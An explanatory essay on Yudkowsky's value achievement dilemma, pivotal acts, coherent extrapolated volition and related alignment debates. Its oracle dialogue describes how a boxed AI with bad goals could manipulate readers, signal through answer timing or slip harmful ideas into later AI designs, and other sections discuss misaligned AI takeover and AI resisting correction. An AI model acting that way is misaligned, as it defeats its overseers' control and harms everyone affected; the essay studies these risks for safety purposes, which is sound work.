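# The value achievement dilemma: reaching good outcomes, not just avoiding catastrophe

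## The question and the argument behind it

The value achievement dilemma is the question of how intelligent life from Earth can achieve, over the very long run, an acceptable share of the value it could achieve. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI more capable than people. He wanted to place AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems that produce good outcomes when run, within a larger problem. He could then ask whether any given plan, if it succeeded, would help with that larger problem.

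Yudkowsky set out the question in *Value achievement dilemma*, an entry on Arbital, a reference website whose makers hoped it would succeed Wikipedia. He pitched the idea for the site around the summer of 2014, according to *Arbital postmortem*, and the project ended in 2017. The entry is undated, but *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* dates the site's writing on alignment to about 2015 to 2017. By 2025 the old site loaded slowly or not at all, and nobody could log in. In February of that year, the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong announced that it had worked with MIRI to move the public content there, in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

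Yudkowsky asks, "How does Earth-originating intelligent life achieve an acceptable proportion of its potential value?" This is a dilemma only in the loose sense of a predicament, not a choice between two bad options. "Value" stands for whatever the future ought to contain. Yudkowsky doesn't put a number on "acceptable", but elsewhere in the entry he describes the aim of alignment work as a clear path to almost all of the achievable value, so he means a high proportion.

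How high depends on what is achievable, which depends on how much matter and energy life from Earth could ever reach. Yudkowsky (2017) calls this total the cosmic endowment, and in *Cosmic endowment* he estimates it at about 4 × 10²⁰ stars, the number that probes could reach before the expansion of the universe carries the rest away. He uses an estimate that solar panels around one star could power about 10⁴² computer operations per second. He assumes that a human-like mind needs 10¹⁶ operations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 operations per synapse per second. He concludes that one star could support at least 10²⁵ such minds. (The division gives 10²⁶, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.) By this calculation, which Yudkowsky labels "extreme handwaving", the endowment could hold at least 10⁵⁴ years of good life if each star lasts a billion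 years.

For comparison, ten billion people living on Earth for the next billion years would have 10¹⁹ years of life between them. If value adds up from life to life, which is contested, that future would achieve about one part in 10³⁵ of the value that was possible. It would then count as a failure by the standard of the question, even if it were peaceful and pleasant throughout.

### Where AI alignment sits

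Yudkowsky arranges the problems as a family tree, with value achievement as the parent:

- Value achievement: how life from Earth gets an acceptable share of its potential value.
  - AI alignment: how to build AIs such that running them leads to outcomes of acceptably high value.
    - Value alignment: how to build AIs that themselves want valuable things to happen.
      - Value identification: how to pick out valuable outcomes in terms that an AI's decision-making can use.
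    - Corrigibility: how to build AIs that do not resist when people try to correct a mistake in their design.
  - Intelligence augmentation: how to make people smarter, preferably without driving them mad or ending up with evil ones.
  - Value selection: how to work out what the word "value" should stand for.

In this scheme, an AI can count as aligned without caring about anything people care about, as long as running it leads to good results. The entry on "value", now on LessWrong, gives the example of a "genie", an AI that carries out orders. Its makers succeed to the extent that the world ends up good by human standards, whatever rule for following orders they give it. Making an AI want the right things is one way to achieve that. Yudkowsky says the work also includes corrigibility and confining an AI to limit the harm it can do.

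The tree also separates reaching a good future from building an AI that does what people intend, two kinds of success that are easy to confuse. People could in principle reach a good future with little help from AI, through smarter humans. They could also intend the wrong thing and build an AI that does exactly that.

### The argument

Why should the whole future hang on how a few problems turn out? The argument has three steps:

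1. In the long run, intelligent life from Earth either goes extinct or becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human.
2. A superintelligence keeps its goals, because changing them would defeat them.
3. So a superintelligent future is either very valuable or nearly worthless, and it stays that way.

Yudkowsky credits the claim about two outcomes to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and to himself. The Arbital entry still has only a reminder to find a citation for his own earlier statement, with two guesses, "CFAI" and "PtS". These are presumably his early texts *Creating Friendly AI* and *The Plan to Singularity*.

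Both outcomes are stable end states, which Yudkowsky calls "attractors". A civilisation that reaches one does not leave it. Extinction is stable because new intelligent life seems unlikely to arise on Earth, especially if the previous kind wrecked the biosphere. Superintelligence is stable because it would presumably spread through the universe and last as long as physics allows. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives reasons to expect this spread. It would take very few resources, since a single self-copying probe would be enough to start settling a large part of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would benefit from distant matter, which it could use to build defences and computers for planning. Spreading across galaxies would also protect a civilisation from being destroyed by a disaster in one place.

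Everything between the two end states is then temporary, because even a small risk of entering one of them compounds over time. Suppose a civilisation has a 1% chance each century of entering one state or the other. Its chance of still being outside both is 37% after 10,000 years and about 1 in 23,000 after 100,000 years. No particular date follows from this argument. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) says that he cares about superintelligence because that is where the value at stake is, and that this does not mean he expects it soon.

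The second step rests on a thought experiment from Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, in which somebody offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he foresees that he would then commit murders, which is bad by his current values. The same logic applies to a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that always does whatever it expects to lead to the most paperclips. It will not remove that goal from itself, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

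The argument that lasting goals could lead to a worthless future also needs Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If intelligence brought good goals with it, a lasting superintelligence would be good news whoever built it. Otherwise, whatever goals happen to be in place when superintelligence arrives will govern a future that extends to other stars. Yudkowsky contrasts an AI that pursues fun, or what its creators' civilisation would want after full reflection, with one that makes paperclips for ever. Stability alone does not show that these extremes are the only options, because a goal can last and still be mediocre. The objection from futures of middling value starts from this point.

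Yudkowsky names three dangers on the way. Careless or, much less probably, malicious builders might create an AI that does not share human values and rapidly improves its own intelligence. Engineered viruses might destroy so much of civilisation that the survivors die out before they reach sufficiently advanced technology. Rival powers with nanotechnology (the ability to build machines molecule by molecule) might fight a war that ends all life. The first danger would lead to a bad superintelligent state, and the other two would lead to extinction. An earlier summary, preserved in the edit history on LessWrong, also mentions insane "uploads" (human minds copied onto computers).

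He also names three routes to the good state. The first is to build a fully aligned autonomous AGI, a general AI that pursues an open-ended goal on its own judgement. The second is to build a Task AGI, a general AI that carries out limited tasks set by people, and make it powerful enough to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AGI. It would need to be aligned only for the task at hand, and would not determine the future by itself. The third is smarter humans, either individuals or groups with their brains linked by computer, who are able and willing to solve alignment. All three routes involve some kind of alignment, so the alternatives to it are mostly other ways to achieve it or to gain time for it. A route must also be feasible enough to attempt, and its success must change the situation enough.

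### Could civilisation stay in between?

The compound-risk argument holds only if the risk does not fall too fast, a condition it leaves unstated. If the risk is the same 1% this century but halves in each century that follows, the risks over all time add up to 2%, and the civilisation will most probably never reach either end state. The claim that it will "eventually" reach one is therefore a bet that no civilisation short of superintelligence can keep reducing its risks.

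One candidate for such a civilisation is a world that permanently holds back its own technology. Bostrom lists plausible reasons why a power without rivals might do so. Its values might forbid some line of research, it might have bound itself by an earlier commitment, or it might fear that a new technology would help rebels or make its own collapse bloodier. But the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, so a civilisation that never leaves will go extinct. It would also have to enforce its ban on every laboratory until then, and one lapse could be enough to undo it. A civilisation that slowly settles other stars while forbidding superintelligence everywhere is harder to dismiss. Enforcing that ban across light-years looks very difficult, but Yudkowsky's short entry doesn't rule it out.

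The other candidate is a world of many competing powers. The LessWrong entry on "value" describes people who expect that no AI will gain enough of an advantage to wipe out humanity or stop other AIs, and that everybody will pursue their own ends and trade. Bostrom notes that an agent that starts late may find the reachable resources already taken, and that uncertainty about other superintelligences complicates matters in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend". The best reply is that a world with many superintelligent powers is still a superintelligent world. The two-outcome claim doesn't require a single ruler, and if the powers fight to the death, the result is extinction, which the claim already includes.

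That reply saves the first step but weakens the conclusion. If several powers with different goals divide the stars among themselves, there is no single goal by which to judge the future good or bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives this division of resources as one of two general arguments against sorting futures into the excellent and the nearly worthless.

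### Would a superintelligence keep its goals?

The argument assumes that Gandhi knows what he wants and what the pill does, and it is weaker if he lacks either piece of knowledge. Arbital's own entry on stable preferences partly concedes this. It says that an agent that plans by consequences and understands how its code relates to the world will want to keep its goals. Whether it succeeds depends on its skill at modifying itself, or on being cautious enough not to try until it has that skill.

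Bostrom lists cases in which an agent would change its goals on purpose. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, so that others can verify this and trust it in a deal. Others might care what its goals are, and reward or punish it accordingly. It might want to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. Or part of its goals might take up more storage than its likely relevance justifies. The first two cases require other agents, so goal stability is least secure in the world of many powers.

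Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they do not know precisely what those values are. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to come to love it for its own sake without feeling that love beforehand. An AI with muddled, half-formed goals is more like this parent than like the paperclip maximiser. Philosophical arguments can also change values. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) discuss arguments that challenge values by pointing to their evolutionary origins. A mind convinced by such an argument might drop a value it had never planned to drop.

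The best answer is that drift ends. A mind that is unhappy with its goals, or confused about them, keeps revising them until it reaches a set it doesn't want to change. This fits a theorem posted under the title *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, which states that a goal-directed agent that is stable under its own reflection acts as though it were maximising the average of one consistent measure of value. The theorem implies that an agent without such a measure is not yet stable, but it doesn't imply that every capable agent is stable.

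Yudkowsky's wording seems to allow for this. The edit history shows that an early draft described any sufficiently advanced agent as stable. The later version describes it as "very likely" to be stable, in its motivations or in its "meta-preference framework", the standards by which it would revise those motivations. A mind could change most of its goals and keep those standards. This is enough to support the claim that a superintelligent future eventually settles and then lasts, but not the claim that it settles on whatever goals the builders put in. That makes the builders' task harder, because they would have to get right both the AI's initial goals and how it revises them.

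### Two senses of "catastrophe"

In the value achievement dilemma, whether reaching good outcomes is a different goal from avoiding catastrophe depends on what "catastrophe" means.

In everyday use, "catastrophe" means extinction or a disaster that kills a great many people. Bostrom's term "existential risk" is wider. It covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, and also anything that permanently and drastically destroys its potential for desirable development. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives two examples that would qualify even if nobody died: a worldwide totalitarian regime that never ends, and a misaligned AI that takes over, makes a future of almost no value, and keeps some humans alive as people keep giant pandas.

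People who work on these risks have long differed in which term they use. In *01-16-2014 conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), Holden Karnofsky said that he was interested in "GCRs", global catastrophic risks, and that arguing over them versus existential risks would be "kind of a silly debate". For many practical purposes he had a point, since a plan to stop engineered pandemics is useful under either label.

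The label does matter for a plan that keeps everybody alive but closes off the rest of the future. An example is a permanent world government that prevents every war and every dangerous AI by freezing technology at its current level. It would completely avoid catastrophe in the everyday sense, but by Yudkowsky's standard it would give up nearly the whole cosmic endowment. His early summary of the dilemma counts the "corruption of the cosmic endowment" as an existential catastrophe alongside extermination. His question seriously challenges people who would call that government a success. Someone who already uses Bostrom's definition would also call it a catastrophe, and so learns less from the question. Yudkowsky's standard and Bostrom's still differ on losses that are permanent but not drastic, such as a future that achieves 80% of what it could have.

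## Two tests for a strategy, and the idea of a pivotal act

If history ends in one of a few stable states, we should judge a plan by how it changes the odds of reaching a good one. Yudkowsky sets two tests for any alternative to aligned AI. It must be easier or safer than the easiest form of alignment that would still be useful, and if it succeeds, it must open a clear path to a good outcome.

The first test is harder to pass than it looks, because the alternative has to be compared with something like a Task AGI that can stop others from building a hostile AI and does little else. That is a much less ambitious version of alignment than an autonomous AGI that people trust with the whole future. The second test is more lenient. A plan can pass without finishing the job, as long as it leaves people able to see how to finish it.

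Either test is easy to pass alone. In Arbital's *Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky gives Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it as examples of a perfectly safe "AI". But most restrictions that make an AI safer also make it less useful.

### The theorem oracle

Yudkowsky's example of a plan that fails is building an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. In his dialogue, Alice thinks such an AI would be safe, but Bob worries that it might have the wrong goals and outwit its keepers. Alice proposes putting it in a sealed chamber on the Moon, inside three layers of simulation. Bob replies that it could still manipulate whoever reads its answers. She limits the answers to a few bits, and he points out that the timing of an answer could carry a message. She then suggests asking which of two policies is better for the world. But nobody could trust the answer, since an oracle with bad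 goals would pick whichever policy led to a future AI that suited those goals.

Alice ends with a very narrow design. People choose a theorem in advance, stated in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms from which mathematicians can derive most of their subject. The oracle searches for a formal proof. A separate program checks the proof and, at a fixed time, outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if not. Nobody ever sees the proof, which the system then destroys. People can trust a 1 whatever the oracle wants, because a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. (A 0 is less informative, as the oracle may have found a proof and withheld it.)

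Bob agrees that this might be safe, but says that it is now useless. In terms of the second test, Arbital's objection is that no known plan would save the world if people just knew that certain theorems had proofs. Alice protests that the oracle could push mathematics forward by more than two centuries. Bob accepts that this would put some fields decades ahead, but thinks MIRI's field would gain only a week or a month, because most of its work is thinking up the theorems. The oracle could suggest theorems too, but then it could also slip a harmful idea into the design of the next AI.

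This argument rests on the absence of a known plan, and Yudkowsky treats it that way. He writes that if somebody found a clever use for the oracle that led directly to a win, MIRI would make it a high priority.

### The mind-blind builder and the fifty researchers

An early draft of the entry on the value achievement dilemma, preserved in its edit history, gave a second example of a strategy that fails. Suppose an AI can design materials and machines molecule by molecule, but its makers have barred it from modelling any mind, human or artificial. This removes much of the danger of manipulation, and its owners could use it to heal the sick and feed the hungry. But the obvious way to protect the world would be to have the AI find and gently shut down every other AI project, and an AI that cannot model agents may be unable to recognise those projects. Somebody else would still build a hostile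 AI, despite these benefits.

The draft allowed one exception: the builder might help make people smarter if it could do so without modelling their minds. Yudkowsky's main example of a plan that passes the second test uses this exception. The AI is again a builder that cannot model human minds in much detail. Its owners ask for a device that scans brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The AI works out how to build one without simulating a whole brain as a test. The owners then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

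At that speed a century of thought takes under four days, and the fifty do half a million person-years of work in a calendar year. They might still fail to solve alignment, or lose their sanity. But they would no longer be racing the rest of the world on equal terms, and they would have time to check their work. Yudkowsky thinks this alone could make the difference between a future with almost all of the possible value and one with almost none. The two builders have nearly the same abilities, so whether an AI passes the second test depends heavily on whether anyone has thought of the right use for it.

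### What counts as a pivotal act

A "pivotal act" is an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. It either secures a win or drastically raises the chance of one. "Pivotal" used to cover disasters too, such as building a paperclip maximiser. That left researchers without a crisp term for winning moves, and by late 2021 they used the word only for good events. Yudkowsky agreed to let another writer revise the entry to match. One LessWrong reader suspected that "researchers" here meant about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. The bad counterpart of a pivotal act is an existential catastrophe, and "astronomically significant events" covers both.

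Yudkowsky calls the term "guarded", meaning that he asks people not to stretch it. For example, a funder who fears extinction might offer grants for "AI safety". A paper on how driverless lorries cause unemployment is much easier to finish than one on controlling something smarter than its makers, so an applicant is tempted to propose the easier paper and argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Even if every link holds, lorry drivers' jobs are one of a great many influences on the world economy, and their effect on the race to build AI is tiny. The uploaded researchers are different because there would be no uploads without the act.

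He admits that nobody would need this kind of reasoning if they could put solid numbers on how much each action helps. His list of potential pivotal acts includes raising human intelligence well above that of the smartest people alive. Curing cancer, making a billion dollars and proving the Riemann Hypothesis are not pivotal. Borderline cases include a world government that closely monitors dangerous technology and a gene therapy that raises everyone's IQ to at least 120.

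Arbital also compares technological development to dealing cards from a deck. Red aces are good superintelligences, black aces are bad ones, and the many other cards are lesser technologies. Dealing continues until an ace or some other game-ending card turns up. People sometimes argue that companies will build voice assistants because customers want those more than general AI. In the analogy, this only means that some other cards are dealt before the first ace.

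A joker that prevents any ace from ever appearing would be astronomically significant, though not necessarily good. A card that changed the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the game went on. A card that slowed the dealing by 1% would be neither astronomically significant nor pivotal. The hardest case is a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, which Yudkowsky calls highly desirable but not pivotal. An action can be worth taking without being pivotal, because even one percentage point is worth an enormous amount when the whole cosmic endowment is at stake.

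### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

One of Yudkowsky's examples of a non-pivotal event has since happened. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He made it with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step.

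The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematics library, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent checkers on an inert copy, so that any malicious code in the original could not affect the checks. Two of those checkers come with their own proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. This is close to the verifier in Alice's design.

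The big difference is that people can keep the proof and study it, whereas Alice's oracle gives them one bit. For now this advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof, and Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Mathematicians can still search the proof for new ideas.

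Verified software has more direct uses. Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that people had missed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply only to chosen entry points, inputs under 64 MB and a modelled computing environment.

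Neither result changed the strategic situation in Yudkowsky's sense. Other projects can still build more capable AI, and nobody can yet align a superintelligence. Software that attackers cannot break would make some catastrophes harder to cause. Rebuilding most of the world's software this way might make the world a good deal safer, but it would still be one contribution to security among many.

Better provers might help with alignment itself. A forum post, *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, proposes twenty uses for a much more capable oracle, one that accepts questions in ordinary mathematical language, formalises them, proves the answer and summarises the proof for people. One use is a provably "helpful, harmless and honest" chatbot. Commenters replied that stating such a property formally is the hard part, and that an AI able to do so would be far more than a theorem prover.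 The poster estimated that only two or three of the uses would be practical with systems built before the "singularity".

Engineers have run into the same difficulty with ordinary programs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a post on a verification company's blog, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specification, the exact statement of what a program should do. Bob made much the same point about thinking up theorems. An AI that could also supply the right specifications for alignment might well change the situation, but it would no longer have the restrictions that made the oracle safe, and neither does Claude, a general-purpose model.

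### A worked example

A small calculation makes the second test more concrete. Its numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that each year a civilisation has a chance *g* of reaching a good end state, *b* of ending in misaligned superintelligence and *e* of going extinct in some other way. Write *s* for the sum of the three. The chance of getting through *n* years without reaching any of them is (1 − *s*)ⁿ, so the total chance of a good end is

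*g* + *g*(1 − *s*) + *g*(1 − *s*)² + … = *g*/*s* = *g*/(*g* + *b* + *e*).

| Case | *g* | *b* | *e* | Chance of a good end | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 10% | 50 years |
| AI at half speed | 0.1% | 0.85% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 95 years |
| AI stopped | 0 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0% | 667 years |
| AI stopped, people made smarter | 0.35% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 70% | 200 years |

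Halving the speed of AI development delays good and bad superintelligence alike, so the odds of a good outcome hardly change. They get slightly worse because other disasters have more time to happen. Stopping AI, with a small yearly chance that somebody evades the ban, gives people several more centuries on average, which they would surely value, but it still ends badly. Combining the same ban with a programme to make people smarter does far better, because it gives them a way to reach the good state.

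Delay may itself raise *g* by giving researchers time to solve alignment, and this is the most important effect that constant rates leave out. Suppose that after thirty years of research half of all new superintelligences would be good, so that *g* and *b* become 0.95% each. Without a slowdown, the chance of a good end is then about 30%. If AI development runs at half speed for those thirty years, the chance rises to about 37%, because the civilisation is more likely to still be undecided when the research pays off. This assumes that alignment research doesn't slow down too. The model also treats the three risks as independent, but enforcing a ban might start a war and so raise *e*.

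A LessWrong reader complained that people had begun to call anything that delays AGI by a few years a pivotal act. The reply was that a delay does qualify if it comes with a second plan for using the extra time to reach a good outcome, and if it lasts long enough for that plan to work. MIRI's 2017 plan and its later call for a halt both depend on what people would do with the time gained.

### Who should carry it out?

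The most discussed pivotal act is the forcible shutdown of all rival AI projects by whoever first builds a safe AGI. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that merely intending such an act does harm. A laboratory with this aim would have to hire people willing to be hostile to the rest of the world. Other institutions would stop trusting it, and its own staff would come to distrust one another. Rivals would fear sabotage and hurry to build AGI first. If the laboratory did gain the power to act, it would be under pressure to use that power rashly.

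Critch also denied that the shutdown follows from its premises. He accepted that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an AI that kills everyone. But he argued that a laboratory close to AGI could show influential outsiders what its systems can do, and they could then help to regulate the technology. He accepted some use of force. He thought that humanity should have ways to disable dangerous hardware in an emergency, but that AGI developers should not plan them. He proposed a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each put part of the change in place.

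The most direct reply was that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Critics said that people who favour a unilateral act have considered governments but expect them not to listen in time. One critic distinguished an action that is unlikely to cause a disaster from one that is unlikely to be followed by one. For example, when American regulators restricted Covid tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk of harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

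The two sides disagree mainly about how much institutions will respond to evidence. Even if Critch's objection is right, the second test still applies, because a process spread over many institutions must also lead to a good outcome. His objection is to one way of passing the test, and it is strongest against a laboratory that announces that it intends to perform a pivotal act years before it can do so.

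### Is there a sharp line?

A commenter on LessWrong objected to the concept of a "pivotal act" itself, arguing that it introduces an artificial break into a continuum of more and less helpful actions and encourages heroics. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by adding layers of defence at many points, so that a failure in one place does not spread, rather than relying on one decisive intervention. He expected most of the safety of AI to come about in a similar way, helped by the commercial incentive to build systems that do what customers want.

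We can use the numbers above to support him. Suppose fifty separate measures each cut *b* by 5%, starting from the first row of the table. No single measure raises the chance of a good outcome by even one percentage point, so none is pivotal. Together they raise it from 10% to about 46%.

His opponent replied that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without some major deliberate action. He added that knowing heroics seldom work doesn't help people recognise the exceptions. Another participant observed that many plans sound helpful but would not end the danger even if people carried out all of them. This is the main weakness of the fifty measures, because the calculation assumes that each one reduces whatever risk the others have left, while a superintelligence that defeats one defence may defeat the rest for the same reason. The commenter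 himself saw value in asking what safe end a plan implies. People can ask that about a whole set of measures without requiring any one of them to be decisive, which keeps the useful part of the second test without its sharp line between decisive actions and all others.

### Would stopping rivals buy time?

Thomas Cederborg, in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, assumes a pivotal act that goes almost as well as a supporter could hope. In this scenario, a group of people who have been enhancing their own intelligence builds a limited AI that uploads them, permanently removes the threat from rival projects and keeps everyone calm and sane. The group can vote by majority to launch an autonomous AGI or to take away the vote of any member whom the enhancement has damaged.

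The group has tried each new version of the enhancement on only a quarter of its members. After the upload, the most recently enhanced members realise that their values have shifted. If the others find out, these members will lose their votes and any say in what the AGI will aim for. This gives them a reason to press for an immediate launch, using a proposal that nobody has examined thoroughly. They are the most capable minds in the group, so they may well persuade the rest. Even without hidden changes of values, a slowly shrinking majority has the same reason to hurry if a launch needs two thirds of the votes in a referendum.

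One commenter answered that an act that does not buy ample time is by definition not pivotal. Another pointed out that the example of the fifty uploaded researchers counts as pivotal on Arbital even though the researchers might fail, and the first commenter accepted this. Cederborg still changed his title, because the original had called the AI's work a pivotal act and he did not want to imply that launching the AI was good.

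His scenario is detailed and therefore unlikely, as he recognises, and the altered members might confess. But he needs only one plausible case to refute the claim that people can safely wait until after the pivotal act to choose the AGI's goals. Yudkowsky's own candidate for those goals, coherent extrapolated volition, is meant for that later step. Cederborg concludes that people should start looking for flaws in such proposals now, because building an AI that hits its target takes a different skill from noticing that the target is bad.

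## What counts as value, and who decides

Cederborg's advice to look for flaws early applies to value selection, the task of deciding what "value" means. People who disagree about ethics can agree that paperclips would be a poor use of the galaxies without defining the word. But anyone about to give a superintelligence an open-ended goal has to define value as something a machine can work out. Yudkowsky's proposed definition is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

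### From a glass of juice to a goal for an AI

In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky starts with a friend who asks you to bring orange juice from the fridge. There is no orange juice, but there is lemonade, so you bring that instead. You have "extrapolated" your friend's "volition" by working out what they would want if they knew what was in the fridge.

CEV would do this for every living person, and would change much more than one fact:

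1. The AI works out what each person would want if they knew everything it knows.
2. It also supposes that they could consider all the arguments. Someone set on revenge might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations.
3. It supposes that they understood themselves. Someone who wants to ban green shoes, supposedly out of goodness, might stop on seeing how much of the motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them.
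4. It compares the results and acts only where they agree. If nearly everyone would still object to being turned into paperclips, it prevents that. If they would still disagree about pizza toppings, it leaves the toppings alone.

"Coherent" refers to the fourth step. In a remark quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky explains that the word is an instruction for the AI to act on whichever parts of people's wishes fit together and to keep options open elsewhere, not a guarantee that the wishes will fit together.

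In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted steering humanity into one particular future to require much more agreement than keeping it out of one.

A list of good values written today might look as bad to later generations as an ancient Greek list would look to us. Yudkowsky suggests the Greeks would have told a superintelligence to pursue glorious death in battle. Instead of listing values, CEV specifies what counts as an improvement in someone's values, such as a change that comes from learning a fact or hearing a better argument.

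### A goal for the second AI

In 2004 Yudkowsky meant CEV to be the starting goal of the first superintelligence, which its makers would have to launch before anyone else built one carelessly. In the Arbital entry, more than a decade later, he considers CEV far too hard for a first attempt. An AI could badly misread even the phrase "know more". He thinks the first AI should be a Task AGI that carries out a pivotal act, and that CEV should be left to a second AI, once the immediate danger has passed. In its later plans, MIRI puts a long period of reflection at the same point.

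A wiki claim that Yudkowsky soon called the 2004 version obsolete seems to be based on a joke. He opened the paper by predicting that it would last until late June, when he planned "to have an unexpected insight". He then added that the insight had taken two days, but that the text was still roughly right. The LessWrong entry, as edited in April 2026, doesn't include the claim.

People could agree on CEV at the start, even though it comes second. Yudkowsky compares two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program a number into an AI, but both might accept an AI that weighs the evidence by the rules of probability. Similarly, rivals might agree to extrapolate everyone's wishes while nobody knows the result. Then Alice cannot easily persuade Carol that the AI should follow Alice's wishes rather than Bob's. She would have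 to show that hers are closer to Carol's, and Carol might as well ask for her own to count too.

### Whose wishes, and with what weight?

The most obvious objection is that people's extrapolated wishes may not agree. Yudkowsky replies that we often help groups whose members want different things. If two people want juice and you can bring only one kind, you bring one they both like or, if there isn't one, toss a coin. He adds that if extrapolation showed no agreement even on avoiding death by paperclip maximiser, he would suspect the method was flawed. This is a good answer for disasters, which nearly everyone wants to avoid. It works less well for distributing the stars, because an AI that stays out of matters people disagree about, such as pizza toppings, would leave the stars to whoever gets there first.

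Yudkowsky argues for giving every living person equal weight because this is a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without bargaining. It covers everyone in present-day politics, as well as young children and isolated tribes, who have no say now but will live with the result. The dead, animals and aliens count only if living people, on reflection, would want them to.

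A commenter under the Arbital entry replied that this is only one of many plausible focal points. Alternatives include giving equal weight to every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate, giving equal weight to every human who has ever lived, or weighting people by their present influence. If the aim is to prevent a fight over AI, the natural rule would give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Equal weights would take influence from almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The commenter doubted that growing wealth would remove the conflict, because many people care about the world at large as well as their own lives.

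The objection is strong because Yudkowsky's case depends largely on who might otherwise protest, which is a reason to include the powerful but doesn't settle whose interests matter. He himself raises a related problem, which is that 90% of people might, even after full reflection, accept a world in which they could own and hurt artificial minds. He suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors veto that result. The AI would then try again without those who would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had the power, and shut down safely if that failed too. But this gives the builders a special say, and CEV was partly meant to remove the temptation to take one.

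### The spiteful one per cent

The Arbital entry uses Bostrom's idea of a parliament to combine people's wishes. Delegates for different views bargain and can concentrate their influence on what they care about most. Vegans could then protect animals without a majority, since few people would care strongly about hurting animals.

Cederborg found a flaw in what happens if the bargaining fails. In Bostrom's original version, each delegate then has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose that 1% of delegates sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if the other 99% all agree on heaven, failure is worth the following to each of them:

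0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

If they hand over every resource in exchange for a promise of no hell, they get 0, which is slightly better, so the spiteful 1% can take the whole future.

In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator baseline. He wrote that anyone who might miss the point, potentially including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. The flaw is in one bargaining rule and doesn't undermine the idea of extrapolation. But it went uncorrected for years in the main description of the proposal, which supports Cederborg's advice.

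### How much value does survival secure?

In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI was certain that if people aligned a superintelligence with their ideal values, the future would have at least 95% of its potential value. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that most futures in which humanity survives will fall far short of that.

The philosopher William MacAskill separates two quantities. *S* is the chance of getting through this century without losing nearly all future value to extinction or an AI takeover. *F* is the average value of the future if we survive in this sense, as a share of the best that is feasible. The expected value is *S* × *F*. Making survival certain adds *F*(1 − *S*), and making every surviving future as good as possible adds *S*(1 − *F*). The first two rows below use MacAskill's numbers. The third is an illustration combining Soares's 95% with a low chance of survival.

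| *S* | *F* | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best future | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 10% | 95% | 85.5% | 0.5% | 1/171 |

With the first row's numbers, raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival, while with the third row's, survival is almost the whole problem. The arithmetic is right in both cases, so the disagreement is over the inputs. The calculation also covers only the size of the problems. MacAskill is unsure how much anyone can do about *F*, and concludes that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

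An average of 10% could mean that every surviving future is mediocre, or that one in ten is superb and the rest are nearly worthless. The second reading fits the claim that outcomes are nearly all-or-nothing. It conflicts only with the claim that alignment decides which outcome we get, which MacAskill and Moorhouse reject in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The numbers overstate their disagreement with Soares, because he assumes alignment with ideal values, while *F* also covers futures in which AI faithfully serves much worse values.

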